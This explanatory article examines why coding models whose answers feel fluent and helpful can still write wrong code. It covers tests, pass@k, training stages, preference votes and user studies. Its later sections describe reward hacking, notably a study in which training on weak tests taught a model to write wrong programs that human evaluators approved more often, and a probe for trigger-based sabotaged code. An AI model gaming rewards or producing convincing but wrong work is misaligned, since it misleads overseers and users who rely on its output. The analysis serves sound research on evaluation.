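# Code correctness and fluency in coding models: why a model that feels helpful can still write wrong code

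## What do correct, fluent and helpful mean for code written by a model?

A coding model is a large language model, trained on text and code, that people use to write computer programs. Developers use it through a chat window, an editor that suggests completions as they type, or a tool that works on a whole project with little supervision. They can judge the code by whether it does its job and by how good the answer seems to them. Researchers mostly measure the first by running the program against tests and the second by collecting ratings and votes. Companies train models on both kinds of evidence. The two can agree, since people like code that works, but they can also differ, because a program can read very well and still compute the wrong thing.

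### Correctness needs a specification

A program is functionally correct if it gives the required result on every input that its specification covers. The specification states what the program must do. It may be a set of logical formulas, though with coding models it is usually a sentence or two in a prompt. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (2024) describes the prompt as setting a "program contract" that the code either conforms to or doesn't. *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines correctness by how each statement changes the values of the program's variables when it runs, rather than by the wording of the code.

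Take a small task. Given a list of intervals, say the booked hours of a meeting room, merge the ones that overlap and return the result in order. A model might write this Python function:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    """Merge overlapping intervals and return them in order."""
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
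        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by their start and goes through them in order, building a list of merged intervals. If the next interval starts before the last merged one ends, the two overlap, and the function sets the merged interval's end to the new interval's end. Otherwise it adds the new interval to the list.

For [1,4] and [2,5] it correctly returns [1,5]. For [1,10] and [2,3] it returns [1,3] instead of [1,10], which drops seven booked hours. The fix takes one expression, `max(merged[-1][1], end)`, which sets the last end to the larger of the two ends. The bug appears only when one interval sits inside another, so someone who tries two or three ordinary cases may miss it.

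The phrase "the ones that overlap" in the request is also ambiguous about bookings that share only an endpoint, such as [1,4] and [4,6]. The function merges these, which is neither right nor wrong until somebody decides whether they count as overlapping. Its output for [1,10] and [2,3] is wrong under any reading of the request.

Code like this rarely arrives alone. Beside it a model might well put an explanation of this kind:

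> This solution sorts the intervals by start time, so any overlap must involve the most recently merged interval. When it finds an overlap, it extends that interval to cover both. It runs in O(n log n) time and handles edge cases such as empty input, unsorted input and touching intervals.

Nearly all of that is true. Sorting does mean that only the last merged interval matters, the running time is as stated (it grows a little faster than the length of the list), and the function handles every edge case mentioned. The false part is "extends that interval to cover both", which describes the function the model should have written. To catch the error, a reader has to notice that setting an interval's end differs from extending it.

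### Fluent code, and code that seems helpful

Code and its explanation are fluent when they read as competent, which means they are idiomatic, tidy, confident and clear. The interval function is fluent, but a correct version with single-letter names, no comments and a clumsy double loop would not be. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists readability, maintainability and consistent style among the qualities that tests of functional correctness miss. These qualities matter because teams have to work with code for years, but code can be readable and still not work.

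An early measurement suggests how loosely the text of a program is tied to its behaviour. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python. They scored its programs with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference. Wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. It is easy to see how. The faulty interval function matches a correct one in all but a single expression, while a correct solution by another method, such as counting starts and ends along a timeline, might share hardly a line with the reference. (BLEU measures resemblance and not polish, so the finding bears on fluency only indirectly.)

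Perceived helpfulness is a user's judgement that an answer is useful, expressed through a rating, a vote or accepting a suggestion. It depends on how correct the answer looks to the user, as well as its fluency, its speed and whether it addressed their problem. A programmer who spots the missing `max` in the interval function within ten seconds can reasonably find the function helpful, because it still saved some typing. The problem is that a programmer who misses the bug may give the same rating.

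### Tests, and how often a model passes them

Nobody can run `merge` on every possible list of intervals, so evaluators approximate correctness with unit tests. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one:

```python
assert merge([[1, 4], [2, 5]]) == [[1, 5]]      # passes
assert merge([[1, 10], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 10]]    # fails
```

Chen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, and they argue that human developers largely judge code the same way. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Much later work has kept this convention, but a test suite can accept a wrong program, which is called a false positive. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found such cases by adding tests to HumanEval.

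The tests that decide a score are usually hidden tests, which the model does not see while it writes. If it could see them, it could copy the expected answers into the program instead of computing them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a full account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, reports that for long software tasks the system loads the tests into the working environment only after the model has finished.

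A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, because the software that runs it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, they generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

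where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. C(n, k) counts every possible set of k programs from the n, and C(n−c, k) counts the sets that contain only failures. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random all fail, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one passes. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of the interval function and three pass. At k=1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. At k=5 it gives 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5), which is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 30% as the exact pass rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives only 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. They generated 200 programs per problem to keep the formula's estimates steady.

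The 0.92 would mean little to someone with five programs and no way to tell which are correct, because for any k above 1 the measure assumes that somebody who already has the tests picks the winner. Chen and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters using Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem, and 77.5% with a hundred programs per problem when they used the tests to pick one. When they instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, about seven points more than with a single random program and 33 points less than with the tests.

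Models newer than Codex score much higher at k=1, but the gap persists. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, Chang and colleagues tested a version of their model that had not yet trained on running code. It scored 68.6% at k=1, the figure that applies to someone who takes the first answer, and 85.1% at k=8.

### The stages of training

Developers train a coding model in stages, whose number and order vary from one laboratory to another.

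**Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter midtraining stage followed, with 100 billion tokens of data selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. No program runs during either stage. Jiang and colleagues stress that the model gets no direct signal from tests or execution, since the objective is to fit the text. In the interval function, setting the last end to `end` and taking the `max` are both plausible continuations, and pretraining favours whichever is likelier given the surrounding text. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as "knowledge without behavior", meaning that it knows a great deal but does almost nothing with that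 knowledge on command.

In **fine-tuning on examples**, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Chang and colleagues used about nine million examples. The model learns the form of a useful reply, such as code in a marked block with an explanation beside it. Running code can influence this training indirectly, by determining which examples are used. For one set of Python problems, Ettinger and colleagues had another model write up to sixteen answers to each problem, then filtered the answers by running them on tests written by yet another model. But the model being trained only imitates the remaining answers and gets no feedback on what its own programs would do when run.

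**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains the model toward answers that people approve of. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and the coding model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, is an early example. Raters may run the code before choosing, but the method does not require it, and the reward model scores the code's text without running it.

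Any such score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking is when a model raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Chang and colleagues regard learned rewards as especially prone to this, so they put RLHF last in their sequence to shorten the time the model spends training against a score it could game. They use RLHF for open-ended qualities such as conciseness, where no hard check exists.

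**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name, for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints. For code, the check runs the answer. Chang and colleagues take the last block of code in the model's reply and run it on up to 50 tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a bad program can do no damage). The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Ettinger and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of tests passed. If the tests include one interval inside another, the faulty function gets 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, however good its explanation.

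Of these four stages, only RLVR depends by design on what the model's own code does when it runs. It is also narrow, in that the check Chang and colleagues describe scores the code block but not the explanation around it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) sensibly assigns verifiable rewards to tasks that have an objective check and a learned reward model to tasks that don't. A single answer to a coding question can easily contain both material that can be checked objectively and material that can't.

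### Coding agents and preference leaderboards

A coding agent is a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. Chang and colleagues trained one whose only tool executes a shell command and returns the output, any error messages and an exit code. It may use that tool tens or hundreds of times on one task. Whatever its training rewarded, an agent can run its own code before handing the work over. It could find the fault in the interval function this way if it tests one interval inside another.

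A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes. A user makes a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the answer they prefer. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes one such leaderboard, which uses the Bradley-Terry model to give each coding model a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,000 of these pairwise votes inside programmers' own editors.

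Voters can also judge whole applications. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* presents Code Arena, where models build working websites and people compare them on functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste. These votes are evidence about whether the code works, but only for what the voter tried. A room-booking site built on the faulty `merge` would look fine to someone who books 1 to 4 and then 2 to 5. To see it fail, they would have to book a short meeting inside a long one.

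## Do people's impressions of a coding model track whether its code works?

People's impressions of a coding model partly track whether its code works. When programmers compare a correct answer with an incorrect one and have time to check, they choose the correct one more often than not. But they miss many errors, and when all the answers more or less work, they choose the one that reads best.

### Two early studies of ChatGPT's answers

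Two early studies compared answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, with human answers from Stack Overflow. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and the person who asked can mark one reply as accepted. GPT-3.5 and its error rates are long out of date, but the way people judged its answers is still informative. The lead authors, one at Purdue University and the other at Virginia Tech, are both named Kabir.

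Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue (2024) put 517 questions to ChatGPT in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* and checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials. They counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any error of fact, concept, code or terminology, and by that strict standard 52% were incorrect. Faulty code appeared in 28% of the incorrect answers, and very little of it looked broken. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, while 48% were wrong logic and 39% were wrong use of a library or function.

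The team then asked 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Both answers had the same formatting and appeared in random order. Participants had 20 minutes, got through about five questions each, and could run the code or search the web, though not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Overall, their impressions followed correctness. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time, and they rated the correctness of human answers at 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

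The participants also failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, even though all of them ran code from at least one answer. When asked why, seven of the 12 said the explanations were logical and thorough and the solutions were easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between participants' familiarity with a topic and the errors they missed.

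Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were incorrect. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the study's eight questions (63%), so if participants had chosen at random, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they picked would have been incorrect. With 12 participants, the difference between 63% and 77% means little, but there is no sign that those who preferred ChatGPT's answers filtered out the wrong ones.

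Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, found the opposite preference. They gave 30 Java developers ten pairs of answers each without saying where the answers came from. The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of the 300 comparisons. They also marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and chose the more readable and the more informative answer in each pair. Preference for ChatGPT's answer correlated at 0.26 with how correct they thought it was, at 0.70 with readability and at 0.73 with informativeness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

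The 0.26 mostly shows how people choose between answers when correctness is not at issue, so it doesn't prove that developers don't care about correctness. The raters judged correctness themselves, and two thirds of them had only one or two years of Java experience. The researchers also compared all the answers and found none fundamentally wrong. If nearly every answer is right, correctness varies too little to explain much about people's choices.

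The two studies probably disagree because they used different questions, since both gave people about four minutes per pair and concealed the source. The Virginia Tech questions came from threads that developers had cited in their projects, and such threads tend to be well known. The Purdue study deliberately mixed popular questions with obscure ones, and GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the popular questions correctly but only 42% of the least viewed. Raters leaned toward the human answers when they saw many errors, and otherwise toward the clearer writing.

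Kabir and colleagues at Virginia Tech also tested the model on maintenance work, in which it revised files from real projects. In 22 of 48 tasks, its revision matched what the project's developers had done. Thirteen of the files came from projects that the researchers could compile. Eleven of those revised files compiled, but only five did what the developers' version did. In two of the others, the model's check for whether a character is printable covered fewer corner cases than the developers' check. This standard is strict, because a revision can differ from the developers' and still be acceptable. Even so, the fact that code compiled was weak evidence that it was correct, as was the fact that it read well.

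### Ratings from programmers at work

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had more than 200 programmers work on coding tasks rather than rate answers to other people's questions. Some had an AI assistant and some did not. The study measured how much the programmers got done and, as a sign of preference, how often they accepted the assistant's completions or copied code from its chat. Models with higher benchmark scores made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the difference in scores. The preference measures did not correlate with productivity. This makes sense because programmers can accept a suggestion with one keystroke and only have to deal with its faults later, while debugging.

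Votes in Copilot Arena, which programmers cast inside their own editors, show a similar pattern. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-IF* that the arena's ranking of models correlates only weakly, and in some cases negatively, with scores on popular benchmarks of functional correctness. Voters may be rewarding something other than working code, or the votes and benchmarks may measure different skills. A completion in an editor has to fit a half-written file that follows someone else's naming and coding habits, while a benchmark problem usually stands alone. A model could be good at one and mediocre at the other. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because nobody ran tests on the completions that people voted for.

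### What changes when voters can run the code

If people misjudge code because they only read it, letting them run it should help. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a voting site on that idea. Like other preference leaderboards, it pairs unnamed models, but it also runs both programs and shows the results side by side, whether they are web pages, games, charts or printed output. Users can interact with the results and edit the code before they vote. The site shows neither result until both programs have run, so that users don't favor a model for being faster.

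Over five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run. To check these votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the original choice. They had to run every program and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80% of the time and the other 86%, while the two experts agreed with each other 83% of the time. The voters therefore agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But the experts were also choosing the answer they liked better, and no hidden tests checked whether the code was correct.

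Zhuo and colleagues had fifteen language models predict the human votes, first from the conversation and code alone, then with the output or screenshots as well. Thirteen of them improved. GPT-4o's agreement with the voters, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, where the possible verdicts were a win for either side or a tie. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a picture shows most of what matters, and smaller for algorithmic problems. The study did not ask people to vote on the same pairs with and without running the code, so it does not directly measure how much execution changes human votes.

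That pattern suggests that running code helps voters catch some errors but not others. A broken page or a game that won't start is obvious at once, but the wrong list that `merge` returns for nested bookings looks like any other list. The time people spent on the results also matters. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. In one session the researchers describe, a user asked for an event planner, tried it by creating a single test event, then complained that the interface was boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours.

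Zhuo and colleagues also compared their ranking of models with others, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. It agreed fairly well with LMArena's ranking from coding votes (0.68) and less well with BigCodeBench, a set of everyday Python tasks scored by tests (0.43). The comparison covers ten models at most, too few for this gap to be good evidence that votes and tests diverge. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so 0.43 is compatible with a fairly strong relationship or with none.

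### Instruction following and the cost of asking for style

Zhong and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, made the most systematic attempt to find out why users vote as they do. They start from the "vibe check", in which a user keeps or rejects code according to whether it feels right, reads cleanly, fits the request and works. They suspected that, besides correctness, users care whether the model follows instructions about how to write the code. For example, if a user asks for a Fibonacci function that uses a loop and the model returns a recursive one, the user can fairly complain even though the code passes the tests.

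To measure this, they built VeriCode, a list of 30 instructions, each with an automatic check that returns pass or fail. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a linter (a program that checks Python code for style and construction problems without running it). They merged overlapping rules, added some instructions about documentation outside the code, and dropped any instruction that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness. Typical instructions on the final list limit lines to 79 characters, require documentation in a named format, or allow no more than two branches in a function.

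Such checks would flag the `merge` function because it has three branches (a loop, an `if` and an `else`), one over the default limit, though its lines are short enough. A model told to respect the limit would have to restructure the function. But none of the 30 checks would detect the missing `max`, since none of them runs the code.

The SWE-IF benchmark attaches five of these instructions to each of 1,140 everyday problems from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Another model chose instructions that suited each problem and did not conflict. Zhong and colleagues then tested 31 models on the everyday problems but only 24 on the contest problems, because the other seven too often failed to return a complete answer. In one version of the test, the model received all the instructions with the problem. In the other, it first solved the problem, then received the instructions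 one at a time and revised its code after each.

Most models wrote more programs that failed the tests when given the instructions, which concern style and construction and in principle should not affect correctness. The table shows this for five models on the contest problems, with pass@1 calculated from the relative losses that Zhong and colleagues report. The last column gives the share of problems on which the model followed all five instructions when given them together.

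| Model | pass@1, no instructions | pass@1, five together | pass@1, five in turn | Obeyed all five (together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| o4 mini | 81.0% | 71.0% | 68.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT 5 | 71.5% | 66.6% | 65.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.4% | 60.4% | 64.9% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 63.6% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2's correctness score fell by ten points, and it still followed all five instructions on only about one problem in eight. On the everyday tasks, models lost an average of 5.8% of their original score when given the instructions all at once and 9.3% when given them one at a time. For a model that had solved half the problems, those losses are about three and five points. Models followed more of the instructions when given them one at a time, but each revision is another chance to break working code, including when someone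 asks a model to tidy code they have already tested.

The loss doesn't occur in every case, since Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on the everyday tasks when it received all five instructions together. Some correct programs also fail the tests. One instruction is to open files with Python's newer `pathlib` library, but according to the VeriCode notes, some test suites replace the old `open` function with a stand-in, which makes correct programs that use `pathlib` fail. However, library instructions make up only about 2% of the instructions on the everyday tasks and almost none on the contest problems. Chance doesn't explain the loss for the Gemini models either, because their scores on the everyday tasks mostly varied by less than 0.35 points between runs.

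### Do votes carry information that tests miss?

Zhong and colleagues next compared these scores with LMArena's coding ratings, which summarise more than 800,000 votes. They gave each model a composite score,

composite = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

where Func is pass@1 on the original problems, IF is the share of problems on which the model obeyed a single added instruction, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They tried different values of α and looked for the one whose composite agreed best with the ratings. The best value always lay somewhere in between. On the everyday tasks it was 0.4 if they compared the scores themselves and 0.7 if they compared only the order of the models. Taken alone, instruction following predicted the order better than correctness did on the everyday tasks, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. On the contest problems correctness alone did better.

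They conclude that human preference contains information about code quality that tests miss, and that developers should measure and train for both. The conclusion is plausible, but the composite supports it less firmly than the number of votes suggests. When α is 0 or 1, the composite is one of the two single scores, so the best mixture can never do worse than either. It would probably do somewhat better even if voters didn't care about instructions, because both scores partly reflect a model's general ability, and averaging them tends to cancel some of their separate errors. The 800,000 votes also reduce to one rating per model, and one of the 31 models has no rating, so the correlation rests on at most 30 points.

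The result also depends on how well the benchmark measures correctness. On BigCodeBench, GPT 5 solved 46.5% of the problems, fewer than the much older GPT-4o (49.8%) and slightly fewer than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (46.9%), a small, cheap model. LMArena's voters rated GPT 5 115 points above both. The benchmark has probably stopped distinguishing between strong models, since GPT 5 is unlikely to be the worst programmer of the three. If so, some of what the votes add on everyday tasks may be information about correctness that these tests miss. On the contest problems, which separate the leading models more widely, the advantage of instruction following disappears.

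Votes carry other things too. LMArena publishes its ratings with and without "style control", a statistical adjustment for features of presentation such as length and formatting. In the September 2025 ratings that Zhong and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4 Opus by 38 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 11 afterwards. The votes were the same in both cases. A longer answer with more headings may well be more useful to read, but the headings don't change what the program computes. A developer who trained a model on the raw votes would be rewarding the presentation along with the code. (The composite still beat the single scores whether or not Zhong and colleagues used the adjusted ratings.)

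Holding correctness fixed can isolate programmers' taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs, each pair meant to solve the same problem. The programs in a pair differed in how heavily they were commented, how far they were split into functions, how readable they were or how efficiently they ran. Seventy-three programmers rated the pairs, three to a pair, on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other. Their ratings spread across the scale, and people rating the same pair could disagree about which program was better. For one pair that differed only in its comments, one rater strongly preferred the heavily commented version, while the other two clearly preferred the other.

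No test could settle that disagreement, so Zhong and colleagues are right that passing tests leaves something out. Maintainers of open-source projects also turn down some patches that pass every test. But the study of taste also shows, by accident, how easily a rater could hold a firm and well-argued opinion about a function's comments without noticing a bug in its code. Both versions in the commented pair return the nth Fibonacci number, and both have the same bug. They reject negative numbers with a message but let zero through. Given zero, the function calls itself with −1 and −2, gets no number back from either call, and crashes.

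Replacing the human voters with models doesn't obviously help. Mokhova and colleagues had 13 language models choose between coding styles, first described in words and then shown as two programs. The models often chose one style in words and the opposite in code. Some that looked consistent were choosing by position. Qwen3-8B's choices in code matched its choices in words 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never picked the same option in both orders.

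### What programmers believe about their own work

In all these studies, people judge code written by someone else or by a machine. Programmers also judge the code they write with an assistant's help, and they decide from that impression whether to keep checking it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants five programming tasks in which a careless solution would leave a security hole, such as encrypting a message or querying a database. Some participants had an assistant based on a Codex model, and others worked without one.

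Overall, participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure. Security flaws are hard to notice because an insecure program usually works on everything its author tries but fails on inputs that an attacker picks. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into rewording their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities. Caution may have helped, or people who know more about security may be more cautious to begin with. The sample was small and consisted largely of students, and the model is several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current assistants. The experiment does show that people's confidence in their code can rise while its correctness falls when they get help.

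A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar mismatch between perceived and actual speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI tools on. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

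The trial measured speed, not correctness, and a slower developer might be producing better code. It is still relevant to impressions because experts judging hours of their own work, on projects they knew well, were on average wrong about whether the tool sped them up or slowed them down. A tool that produces plausible code immediately may feel fast even if reading, correcting and discarding that code takes up the time it saved.

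The slowdown may no longer hold. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though the margin of error on both figures included no effect. METR suspects that the true speedup is larger, because the tasks most likely to show a large benefit may be missing from the data. Some developers refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

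## Does training on human approval make wrong code more convincing?

Programmers approve some wrong code, so a developer who trains a model on their approval will reward some wrong code. The model could then learn to make more of the mistakes that people miss. In the best-known experiment on this question, programmers approved more wrong programs from the model after it was trained. But the experiment rewarded programs for passing two easy tests rather than for people's ratings, so it is better evidence about the effects of training on weak tests than on human approval.

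### Correctness, human judgement and the proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain the mechanism by distinguishing three rewards. The first is true correctness, which the developer wants but which can take experts with unlimited time to establish. The second is human judgement, which the developer can realistically collect, usually from people with little time. The third is the proxy reward, which in ordinary RLHF is the reward model's score. It stands in for human judgement because a model writes far too many programs during training for people to judge each one.

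Raters who try only ordinary bookings will approve the faulty `merge` function, and a reward model trained on their choices will score it highly. As training favours such programs, the proxy reward rises while correctness stays the same. Human approval rises too, because the raters and the reward model miss the same errors.

This makes the failure harder to notice than most reward hacking. Wen and colleagues mention an older model that was rewarded for writing summaries that shared words with a reference summary, and it ended up producing barely readable text. Anyone reading those summaries could see that training had gone wrong, but a developer who looks over a few programs like `merge` will probably think the model has improved.

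### An example with numbers

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, 30% are plainly wrong, perhaps because they crash on the first input, and 30% are plausibly wrong, like `merge`. Raters approve 90% of the correct programs, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 60% of the plausibly wrong ones. The table shows what happens if training turns every plainly wrong program into a plausibly wrong one.

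| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 40% | 40% |
| Plainly wrong programs | 30% | 0% |
| Plausibly wrong programs | 30% | 60% |
| Overall approval | 57% | 72% |
| Share of wrong programs that raters approve | 35% | 60% |
| Share of approved programs that are wrong | 37% | 50% |

Before training, the approval rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.57. After training, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The share of wrong programs that raters approve (the false-positive rate) rises from 35% to 60%. Someone who tracks only approval would see a 15-point gain and miss that half of the approved programs are now wrong.

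Training does not have to go this way. Turning a plainly wrong program into a plausible one raises its chance of approval by 50 points, while turning it into a correct one raises it by 80. If training had made all the plainly wrong programs correct, approval would have reached 81%. So even this flawed reward favours correct programs, as long as the model sometimes writes one for training to reinforce. On problems the model never solves, training can only reinforce plausible mistakes.

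A rising false-positive rate is weak evidence by itself that training has made wrong code more convincing. In the example, the rate rises from 35% to 60% even if training corrects all the plainly wrong programs, because only the plausible mistakes are left. Wen and colleagues control for this by computing the rate only on problems the model gets wrong both before and after training. On those problems, the rate stays at 60% if training corrects the plainly wrong programs and rises from 35% to 60% if training disguises them.

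### The experiment with student programmers

Wen and colleagues used APPS, a benchmark of hard algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on reference solutions to about 2,100 problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a similar number of problems. The model wrote only the program, with no explanation.

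They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based a proxy reward on how people checked code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. The proxy therefore gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. `merge` would quite likely earn a 1, because tests with ordinary overlaps are the easiest.

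Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. Some programs came from the model before reinforcement learning and others from the model after it. The students didn't know which version had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests, but the site blocked copying so that they couldn't ask ChatGPT. They rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. Pay ranged from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident right one.

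After the model was trained on human approval, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, while the share of correct programs barely increased. The evaluators' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3% and close to the error rate of a coin toss. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Because approval and error rose by almost the same amount while correctness barely changed, nearly all the net gain in approval must have come from wrong programs.

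The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The small sample is a bigger concern. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but a statistical test of the average increase gave p = 0.049, barely under the conventional limit of 0.05. One more student with the opposite result might have pushed it over. The test also accounts only for variation among students, and another training run could have produced a somewhat different model.

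### Why the students approved the wrong programs

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the starting model's, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model had put its main logic in a short function called `check`, where an evaluator could find the error by reading. The trained model had written nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. The evaluator tested that program instead, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem, while the starting model's program, which the students found easier to reject, passed 58.3%.

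Wen and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but they were easy, and it had learned to pass easy tests.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One problem asks whether a ticket clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the two previous customers' banknotes without checking that there were two previous customers, and an evaluator spotted this at once. The trained model's program kept a running count and checked that its lookups were valid. An evaluator approved it after it passed five tests, but it was still wrong.

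The programs became more convincing without becoming more fluent, in the sense of tidy code with a clear explanation. They became less pleasant to read and had no accompanying text. The students gave most of the additional approvals of wrong programs with 75% confidence, not 100%, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the students knowing that the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activity could reveal which of its programs were wrong. They trained a small classifier on that activity, adapting a method that had detected another model's deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly. The classifier did little better than guessing on the trained model's wrong programs. Developers had trained the sabotaging model to write flawed code in response to a particular trigger, whereas this model may have had no separate internal state for "this program is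 wrong" that the classifier could detect.

### What the result shows about approval, and about weak tests

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model again with true correctness as the reward, so that a program earned 1 only if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem. Human evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward, and the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was right.

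The control shows that reinforcement learning by itself doesn't make programs misleading. But both rewards came from running tests, with no person involved. The two training runs differed in the number and difficulty of the tests a program had to pass. The comparison most directly shows that a model trained on two easy tests per problem learns to write programs that pass easy tests, including ones people invent later. This makes the experiment an early case of a weak test reward, a problem developers also face when they train on tests without trying to imitate human evaluators.

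The result applies to human approval only if the two-test reward behaves like a human evaluator. Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. The reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two students (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49). For this task, then, the reward was a fair approximation of a programmer who can run the code and has ten minutes to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is correct.

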